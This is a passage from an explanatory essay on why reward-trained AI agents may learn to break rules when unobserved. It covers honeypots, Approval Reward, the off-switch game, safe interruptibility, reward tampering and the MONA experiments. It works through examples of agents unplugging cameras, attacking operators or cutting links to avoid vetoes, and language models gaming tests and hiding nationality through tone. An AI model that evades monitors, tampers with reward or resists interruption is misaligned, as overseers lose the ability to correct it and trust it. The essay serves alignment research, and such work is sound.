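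The robot also has to discover that unwatched crossings go unpunished. After many penalties, it might value every crossing at −35, including unwatched ones. If each experience moves its estimate halfway toward the outcome, three unpunished crossings raise the value of crossing unwatched to −12.5, then −1.25, then about 4.4. After that, it crosses whenever nobody is watching. Until then, it crosses only when it tries something at random. If it does that on 5% of its trips and 10% of trips are unwatched, three unpunished crossings take about 600 trips on average.

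In practice, the robot might have only a clue to whether it is being watched, such as a light on the camera. The robot benefits from crossing if the chance of being noticed is below 10/50, or 20%. Without the clue the chance is 90%, so the clue has to shift the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of being noticed to 4 to 1 against, a factor of 36. If the light is off on every unwatched trip, the robot benefits from crossing when it is off only if it is also off on fewer than one in 36 watched trips. A penalty of 500 points would raise the required factor to 441. If the clue is perfect, no penalty is large enough to stop the robot from crossing when unwatched, because it never incurs the penalty.

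Nothing so far requires the robot to plan, but a robot that plans could also create the conditions it prefers. If unplugging the camera loses the robot 3 points, then unplugging it and crossing earns a net 7 points on a trip that would otherwise have been watched. With the same 50-point penalty for tampering, this is worthwhile as long as the chance of anyone noticing is below 14%. Byrnes worries about this kind of planning, in which the agent treats oversight as an obstacle to remove.

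### Whether punished sneakiness becomes disliked

Perhaps an agent that is punished often enough for sneaky behaviour would come to dislike sneakiness in general. Trainers could encourage this with *honeypots*, fake opportunities to break a rule while apparently unobserved. In the warehouse, they could switch off the camera's light while a second, hidden camera recorded the aisle.

Byrnes responds with the example of a prisoner who tries to escape several times. The guards catch him and punish him harshly each time. After a later riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that will not extradite them. If punishment had removed his wish to escape, the man would wait in the empty prison for the police. Byrnes considers this absurd. The punishments taught the man which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave.

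In a second comparison, Byrnes likens the learner to someone who likes scones and buys a bad one. That person concludes that this scone was bad, still likes good ones, and looks more carefully before buying the next. Byrnes thinks an agent caught by a honeypot would likewise learn to classify that opportunity as the kind that leads to punishment. It would still like violations that go unnoticed, and would be better at recognising them.

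The prisoner wanted to be free before any guard punished him, so his example makes it plausible that punishment can leave an existing desire intact, but it does not show that punishment creates one. The scone comparison similarly assumes that the buyer has already enjoyed some good scones. An agent would learn to seek unnoticed violations only if some of them had been rewarded during training. The trainer partly controls how many are rewarded. If more than a fifth of the trips that look unwatched are honeypots that the robot cannot recognise, crossing on such trips loses points on average, so learning to make an exception for them would not raise its score.

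Byrnes accepts that honeypots can deter an agent and recommends them as a check, but he expects very capable systems to distinguish them from real opportunities. Deterrence also does not refute his claim, which is only about what the agent would do if it were sure it would not be caught.

### Whether the simpler rule wins

Learning systems often favour simple solutions, and "keep the rule" is simpler than "keep the rule except when nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that learning systems already learn exceptions of this sort. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. He thinks a preference for simplicity might decide between the two rules if the agent had no evidence, but here the agent has broken the rule and benefited.

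The game shows that agents can learn such exceptions, but it is weaker evidence that an agent will learn one that is rarely rewarded. Blue ghosts appear regularly and are worth many points, whereas the robot's exception adds 1 point per trip at 90% detection and 0.1 at 99%. A modest preference for simple policies could outweigh such a small advantage for a long time, especially if the robot rarely tries the aisle. After a comment from a reader, Jeremy Gillen, Byrnes corrected a sentence in this part of the essay that had wrongly implied that an algorithm unable to develop complicated preferences could not be dangerous.

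### Graders that improve alongside the agent

Trainers could instead try to improve the judge by training a reward model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks an agent that can fool a person can also fool a model trained on people's labels, and that the model may be easier to fool, because trained classifiers often give strange outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Trainers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but that would also stop the agent from having useful new ideas.

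Alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that the reward function should become smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean using AI assistants to catch sneaky behaviour. Byrnes first objected that the assistants would be imperfect and would end up scheming themselves. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent cannot *systematically* exploit them, a standard that is lower than perfection but still demanding. Shah also complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI had perfect abilities while the helpful ones had flaws. To keep the assistants from scheming, Shah argued, developers could begin with a person who is not scheming and let each trustworthy assistant help oversee the next.

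Byrnes called the last point a valid counterargument and rewrote the passage twice. He had written that training would naturally carry the agent down a smooth slope from flattery through manipulation to mind control. He now grants that good assistants might stop an agent of comparable ability from going far down that slope, and he says the slope is not decisive for his case. He still holds that imperfect detection would leave the agent wanting to break rules unnoticed, and he still warns that the assistants might scheme too.

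Byrnes illustrates why small gaps in oversight could matter so much with a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then says he would like to go to outer space. Adults can easily stop the child from going, but to prevent the wish they would have had to keep him off every hill, tree and climbing frame. Byrnes thinks a few trivial unnoticed violations could similarly be enough to produce a wish for much larger ones.

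The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of imperfection. If an overseer misses one crossing in ten at random, the short cut is worth −35 on average, and the robot has no exception to learn. The robot cannot systematically exploit such an overseer, which is the condition Shah requires. An overseer who misses just as many crossings, but always when the light is off, teaches the robot that exception. Byrnes's argument depends on this second case occurring often enough over a long training run to shape what the agent wants, and he does not estimate how often that is.

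Shah also argued that seeking power should become attractive to an agent only if it pays off within the period each reward covers, which is short at present. Byrnes answered that a planning agent can look beyond the period its training covered, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period itself to grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable tasks take that long. In reply to a proposal for approving an agent's actions one at a time, Byrnes had also argued that training for short-term aims might accidentally produce long-term ones. Shah thought this justified saying "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". Byrnes agreed that the point was secondary and moved it to a footnote.

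### Why language models seem well behaved

Byrnes offers two reasons why chatbots trained on human approval are mostly not scheming already, as his argument might lead one to expect. First, language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict human text, and RLHF adjusts the result only slightly. Developers limit the adjustment because a model that pursues a flawed reward too far tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, whereas a powerful planner with the same reward would find effective strategies for pursuing it. Second, RLHF usually rewards short exchanges, which gives a model little reason to pursue long-term power.

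Both reasons are weaker for models that developers train heavily on tasks whose results a program can check. Byrnes points out that such models have often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to dilute the good behaviour that models pick up from human text. But he is concerned with behaviour that nobody sees, and he regards obvious lies as weak evidence for his own theory because developers can see them and train them away.

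The theory that agents learn not to be caught is hard to test by observing how well a model behaves, because it predicts good behaviour wherever a violation would be detected. More informative experiments would give a model evidence that its grader and its users want different things, then measure whose preferences its behaviour satisfies.

### Habits instead of goals

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, give a different account of what reinforcement does. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their view that values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. The person then tends to seek out that friend when the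 friend is nearby. The reward helped to build this tendency, but the person need not be aiming at reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. If the task were eating pizza, such an agent, given the choice, would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner argues that highly capable agents probably won't be reward optimizers.

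On this view, what the robot learns depends on what it was attending to when the penalties arrived. If the sight of people in the aisle was prominent, it may come to avoid aisles with people in them, and would still do so with the camera off. If the camera's light was the clearest difference between penalised and unpenalised trips, it may come to avoid the aisle when the light is on. Trainers could therefore influence what it learns by controlling which features accompany disapproval. But the theory does not rule out the exception, because an unpunished crossing also strengthens whatever led to it.

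In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm makes successful actions more likely without predicting their consequences. Byrnes is writing about agents that do predict consequences, so the essay does not directly contradict him. The limits of Turner's claim are also disputed. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms.

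Even if Turner is right, part of Byrnes's argument still holds. It requires only that the agent comes to see unnoticed rule-breaking as a good way of getting what it wants. Byrnes says explicitly that he does not assume the agent wants reward for its own sake; it may sincerely want to write a good scientific paper.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks that human brains also learn from reward, so he has to explain why many people keep rules when nobody is watching. The Asterisk magazine article *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience, and the other, which is mostly hardwired, sets the rewards that guide the learning. Byrnes proposes that one of these rewards, which he calls *Approval Reward*, makes people feel good when somebody they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased.

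The effect is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. According to Byrnes, it also occurs, more weakly, when someone only imagines the other person's reaction. A person about to drop litter on an empty street might imagine how a friend would look at them and immediately feel a little worse. Keeping the rule can likewise bring a small pleasure, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He believes that people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, often without being aware of it.

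Byrnes hypothesises that Approval Reward comes from a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps to regulate hunger and other basic drives. He also estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce social norms, but cites no data for the figure. Studies of whether children keep a rule after the adult has left the room can test part of the behaviour he wants to explain, but not the proposed brain circuit.

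*Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of Byrnes's ideas about rewards, describes how a brain could produce a reward from imagination alone. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, which reliably indicate that a person is present. While these detectors are active, a predictor inside the reward system learns which patterns of thought go with being around people. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps running, so just thinking of a person can trigger a real reward or penalty.

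Byrnes uses the example of a spider to show why the predictor has to be inside the reward system. Inborn circuits can detect a large spider in view but cannot directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. If only the visible spider triggered a penalty, a person would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Closing their eyes does not help if the reward system itself responds to the belief that a spider is near.

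The warehouse robot could have a similar predictor of its manager's disapproval. Suppose that planning to cross the aisle triggers an internal penalty of 15 points, even with the camera off. The unwatched short cut is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the robot stays in the corridor. The predictor stops learning during unwatched trips. If it didn't, a single unpunished crossing could halve the penalty to 7.5, and the short cut would be worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the robot would take it again.

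The internal penalty works only if it exceeds 10 points, a fifth of the penalty for a noticed crossing. Byrnes describes imagined approval as only a faint echo of real approval, so it might not outweigh a large enough temptation. This fits ordinary experience, in which people often resist small temptations in private and sometimes give in to large ones.

Byrnes also distinguishes pride from the wish to impress. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow has a goal for the future and may plan or deceive to reach it. Pride depends on what a person is doing and thinking at that moment, so it gives them less reason to manipulate anyone. Approval Reward produces both motives, so a designer who copied it into a machine would get the wish to impress along with the pride.

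### Why the reward needs access to thoughts

A behaviorist reward cannot respond to the crossing on an unwatched trip, because no person or sensor observes it. For the agent to feel disapproval at that moment, its reward must depend on something inside it, such as a thought about what the manager would say. Byrnes calls such a reward function a "mind-reader". In an artificial agent, it would need a form of *interpretability*, the study of how to infer what a neural network is representing from its internal activity.

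Byrnes illustrates the difference with Omega, an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out. Byrnes would refuse because thinking of the aliens' suffering would immediately make him feel bad. An AI in a laboratory with a behaviorist reward would lose nothing by pressing the button unless somebody caught it.

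Today's reinforcement learning agents have nothing like Approval Reward, and Byrnes says researchers do not yet know how to build it. Language models are a less clear case, because they learn from text by people who have Approval Reward and to some extent behave as if they had it too. Byrnes declines to judge whether that behaviour would last as the models became more capable. He expects language models will never reach general human-level ability, so the question matters less to him than to people who disagree.

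A commenter on Byrnes's scheming essay pointed out that if the reward function has access to an agent's thoughts, the agent might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the function rewards. The agent would then still be learning to keep the rule unless it can get away with breaking it, as it did under the old reward. Byrnes partly agreed, since his argument already applies to some rewards that are not behaviorist, such as curiosity. Another reader described deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but it suggests how an agent that can choose its imagined judge might escape disapproval.

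### Doubts about unequal power

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks whether following rules in private depends on a slim chance of being caught. He presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and does not claim to have a solution.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because getting caught is at least conceivable. A machine far more capable than any person might find lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it. On this account, Approval Reward makes groups cooperate when their members have similar power and can shame one another, but fails when one member becomes far stronger than the rest.

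The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet is comfortable disagreeing with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. Fear of disapproval would produce the reverse. The optimist concludes that Byrnes cares about being honest and correct as part of how he sees himself. People can also guide their behaviour by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into approving.

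The pessimist replies that people need real contact to stay on course, and that those with unchecked power often go wrong. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But one politician who never had absolute power is weak evidence about a machine that might have it. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

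Byrnes doubts that seeking approval from particular people is the right way to make an agent honest. If the agent wants the approval of a man called Hugh, Hugh is pleased in every rewarding experience, but the agent is honest in only some. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it affects Hugh's reaction immediately. Byrnes prefers to start from a desire that doesn't involve other people, such as a dislike of being confused. Approval Reward might then turn this into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He thinks something similar happened to him, and concedes that this may be partly why the idea appeals to him.

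He has also withdrawn part of his earlier explanation, which associated the pause in learning with kindness. He now thinks that a pause alone produces things like phobias and aversion to risk. The result depends on whether the reward responds to the right thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy. In the robot, a paused predictor would keep whatever it had learned about the manager, including a mistaken association between disapproval and the camera's light.

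The remaining problem is when to let the predictor learn. If it keeps learning from people's reactions, the agent will eventually reach situations where those reactions no longer match what people intended, as when the manager praises a fast delivery without knowing about the aisle. If it stops learning, its old lessons may no longer apply as the world and the agent's understanding change. For example, a predictor that learned to associate disapproval with yellow floor markings would be useless once the warehouse repainted them. Byrnes thinks both options look unacceptable, but he leans toward continued learning, partly because human societies already live with its risk.

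## Theory: when the overseer stands between the agent and its reward

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone test to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In his account, reported by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator refused a strike, the drone attacked the operator. After the trainers taught it not to do that, it attacked the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

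The test never took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a notice on 2 June 2023 saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of what drones learn. Its logic is still worth checking, because agents in real use have since worked around their restrictions.

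### What the drone would gain

Suppose a mission has 20 targets worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes 6 of them. A drone that obeys earns 140 points. A drone that attacks the operator first can destroy all 20 targets and earn 200 points, minus any penalty for the attack. Attacking still earns more than obeying if the penalty is 50 points, since the drone is left with 150, but not if the penalty is 100. The drone can also stop the vetoes by cutting the radio link, and if that carries no penalty, it earns the full 200.

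The fine for each of these actions has to exceed 60 points, the value of the vetoed targets. An operator who vetoes more targets needs larger fines. If the operator vetoed 12 targets, the drone would gain 120 points by getting rid of the vetoes.

These figures are for a drone that may fire unless somebody tells it not to. The trainers could instead award points only for strikes the operator has approved. The table compares the schemes for a drone that acts against the operator or the link at the start of the mission. The last row is for a drone that gets the operator to reverse three of the six vetoes.

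| What the drone does | Fine of 50 for attacking the operator | Fine of 100 | Fine of 100, and only approved strikes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Attacks the operator | 150 | 100 | −100 |
| Cuts the link | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Wins over the operator on three targets | 170 | 170 | 170 |

If the drone earns reward only for strikes the operator approves, it gains nothing by cutting its link to the operator, and its trainers did not have to anticipate that tactic. But the drone now does best by pressing the operator for approval. It might repeat a request until the operator gives in, or send only the pictures that make a target look dangerous.

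Another fix is to give the drone 10 points for each vetoed target that it spares. It then earns 200 points with or without vetoes, so it has no reason to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, trace such "compensatory rewards" to an earlier proposal by Armstrong. The compensation must exactly match what the drone would have gained from the strike. If the drone loses 1 point for the fuel used in each strike, it nets 9 points for an approved target and 10 for a vetoed one, so it gains by provoking vetoes.

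### An off switch worth keeping

At best, compensation makes the agent indifferent to its overseer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would have a positive reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know U.

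Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the human knows which case applies, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot gains 6 points by deferring because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

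This works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random half the time, as a lightning strike might trigger it, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once. A human who errs is somewhere in between. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε and the action is good with probability p, deferring beats acting at once by

20(1 − p)(1 − ε) − 10pε

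The first term is the harm the human prevents, and the second is the benefit lost when the human stops a good action. The table shows how the balance changes as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
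| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from the human, so it defers only if the human never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

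People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled this. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first makes up for that loss when the robot is unsure and the human tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones.

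A robot can be too uncertain to be useful. If it has a hundred possible actions and no idea which the human prefers, it cannot choose a sensible one to propose. In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty did more harm when it had more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same narrow balance. A robot that is too sure of itself has less reason to accept being switched off, and one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

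Deference depends on information about the situation as well as information about preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who sees everything, and never needs to defer if it sees everything itself. But telling the human more, or the AI less, can sometimes reduce deference.

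In the original game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use them to learn about U, and then decide for itself.

For an agent trained on reward, the larger difficulty is the assumption that the robot starts out wanting what is good for the human and knowing that it may be mistaken about what that is. The drone is certain that each destroyed target earns 10 points. A veto therefore gives it no reason to think the target is worth less, and only reduces its score.

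### Interruptions that teach nothing

Stopping an agent can also distort what it learns even when nobody means to express disapproval. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the walk out, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

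"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as part of the robot's behaviour rather than its environment. When someone presses the interrupt button, a separate policy temporarily chooses the robot's actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often this happens, it still learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Both of the algorithms that Orseau and Armstrong compare learn Q-values, but they move their estimates toward different targets:

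- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the *best* action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action *actually taken* in the next state)

In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or go to a second place and earn 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and going is worth 2. But in the second place, the overseer can force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens on at least half of its visits, going is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning ignores the forced action when it estimates the value of the second place, so it still values going at 2 and goes. Sarsa includes the forced action, values going at 1.75 or less, and stays where nobody interrupts it. A one-line change to Sarsa fixes this by making it update its estimate during an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead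 of the one the overseer forced on it.

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. The overseer therefore cannot interrupt with certainty from the start. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker, long-run version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so that agent's intelligence would not make it resist interruption.

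They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can have the property, and most reinforcement learning on language models uses such methods. Scheduled stops are another gap. A robot that assumes nobody will ever stop it again may start moving a fragile load at 1:59 even though it always shuts down at 2:00. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses further problems that arise in multi-agent systems. It also rejects the popular description of this research as a "big red button", because the hard part is training an agent not to avoid the kill switch, rather than installing one.

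Safe interruptibility limits an overseer's ability to teach rules by stopping the robot. The robot becomes indifferent to being stopped because the stop does not affect how it values its own choices. An overseer who presses the button when the robot enters the forbidden aisle therefore prevents that crossing without teaching the robot to keep out.

### Acting on the reward itself

The operator, the radio link and the button all affect the reward, but the agent might also intervene directly in how the reward is provided. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced agents would do so. When people send a reward to show that they are pleased with something, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can prove that wrong. An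 agent rewarded for people's smiles might likewise aim to produce smiles instead of satisfaction.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it gives up the first theory and tries to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible.

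Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's initial beliefs and how far ahead it looks. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera theory a probability of only 1%. If that theory is right, the paper adds 0.4 to every later reward, so the test is worth about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 points. If making the sign reduces its reward by 1 point, the agent should try it. At a probability of 0.1%, the test would be worth only 0.4 points, and the agent should skip it unless it has many more steps left. An agent that maximized only its next reward would skip the test in either case.

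A fine for covering the camera would not help much, because the fine would have to reach the agent through the same camera.

Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to then defend the camera against every possible threat, including people who might take the paper away. More energy could always reduce the remaining risk, so a powerful enough agent would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth. That conclusion needs several further assumptions, including that an agent could gain so much power and would defeat people who opposed it. The argument also applies only to an agent that forms theories about its reward and plans to maximise it. If Turner is right that reward usually builds habits without becoming the goal, many trained agents will never form such theories.

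Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their worries about each. The remedies include making the agent short-sighted (*myopia*) and training it to imitate people.

### Judging actions instead of results

The drone gains by attacking the operator because it receives the points afterwards, when nobody can object. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Paul Christiano's proposal for a different way to choose actions. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

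Arthur does not try to raise the ratings Hugh will give tomorrow. If the drone worked like Arthur, it would judge cutting the link by what the operator thinks of that action now, and the operator would disapprove however many targets the drone could destroy later. The agent does not need a subtle understanding of people to predict such disapproval. Christiano remarks in Arbital's *Act based agents* that even the vaguest understanding is enough to guess that people would not approve of being killed.

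Byrnes discusses the same distinction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, drawing on the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise a person's evaluation may deceive or brainwash them to get a better evaluation. If the person's current self judges the plan instead, a plan to brainwash them scores badly and the agent rejects it. Byrnes compares this with Approval Reward, in which the imagined disapproval of an admired friend counts against a plan to trick that friend.

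Hugh should penalise unnecessary caution only slightly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so he crosses. If Hugh instead gave an unnecessary detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, Arthur would take the detour.

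Christiano expects this kind of agent to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, but he does not pursue a distorted goal while Hugh resists. However, Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. Christiano suggests strengthening Hugh by giving him more time, computers and assistants, eventually including earlier versions of Arthur.

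Byrnes thinks two problems remain. Nobody can inspect every plan that a fast agent considers, so a learned model has to stand in for Hugh, and its judgements may differ from his. Also, if the agent is inventing advanced technology, Hugh may not understand a plan well enough to have an opinion. Byrnes is sceptical of Christiano's methods for dealing with these problems and says he has no solution of his own.

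Christiano acknowledges that an agent selected during training for earning high ratings in tests need not care about ratings in general. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, but people do not reliably try to have as many as possible. The term "approval-directed" describes how an agent makes decisions, and rewarding an agent with approval does not guarantee that it will decide that way.

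### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method that works with ordinary algorithms. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The team, from Google DeepMind, included Rohin Shah, who debated improved graders with Byrnes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

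r(now) + expected later rewards

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest

r(now) + approval(now)

Here the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its outcome. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

Suppose the operator disapproves of the drone cutting the link and deducts 10 points for it. With ordinary training, the 60 points from the extra strikes still give cutting it a net gain of 50. With MONA, the step is worth −10. Even if the operator doesn't know what the drone is doing to the radio and gives the step 0, MONA creates no incentive to cut the link. Flying toward a legitimate target earns nothing immediately, but the operator can approve of it, so the drone still learns to get there.

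The protection discourages the agent from setting up an exploit, but the agent may still take advantage of one that arises by chance. If a storm brought down the link, a strike that the operator would have vetoed would still score 10 immediately. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step *reward hacking*, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, such as cutting the link and then firing.

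Their theorem makes the same distinction. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) also used these diagrams to analyse tampering with rewards. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

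The first experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. The agent could get around this by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole and then pushing in the first. An agent given ordinary training learned to do this. An agent trained with MONA, with approval based on the intended behaviour, learned to push in one box and stop.

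Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the approval was. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often. When the approval contained a lot of random noise, the fully short-sighted agent often failed at the task, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without using the exploit.

The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, a model trained the ordinary way was writing the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model wrote a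 program that sorted the list. The MONA model earned less training reward but scored better on a separate set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted both models to act as bad programmers, which they think affected learning in subtle ways.

In the third experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

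The model trained the ordinary way scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It described English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, in more doubtful terms than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

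An accident in the experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the first model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still left nationality out and still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions then favoured whatever hints conveyed it.

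MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The exploit returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. Asking better-informed judges may cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden hints, they would correctly forecast a high score, and an overseer who relied on the forecast would unknowingly reward the hints.

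MONA also gives up some good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have disapproved of it. If the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position onward, MONA provably does at least as well as that expert, measured by the task's own reward. But Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training in most cases, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for systems of that time.

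### Whether the agent can find the action

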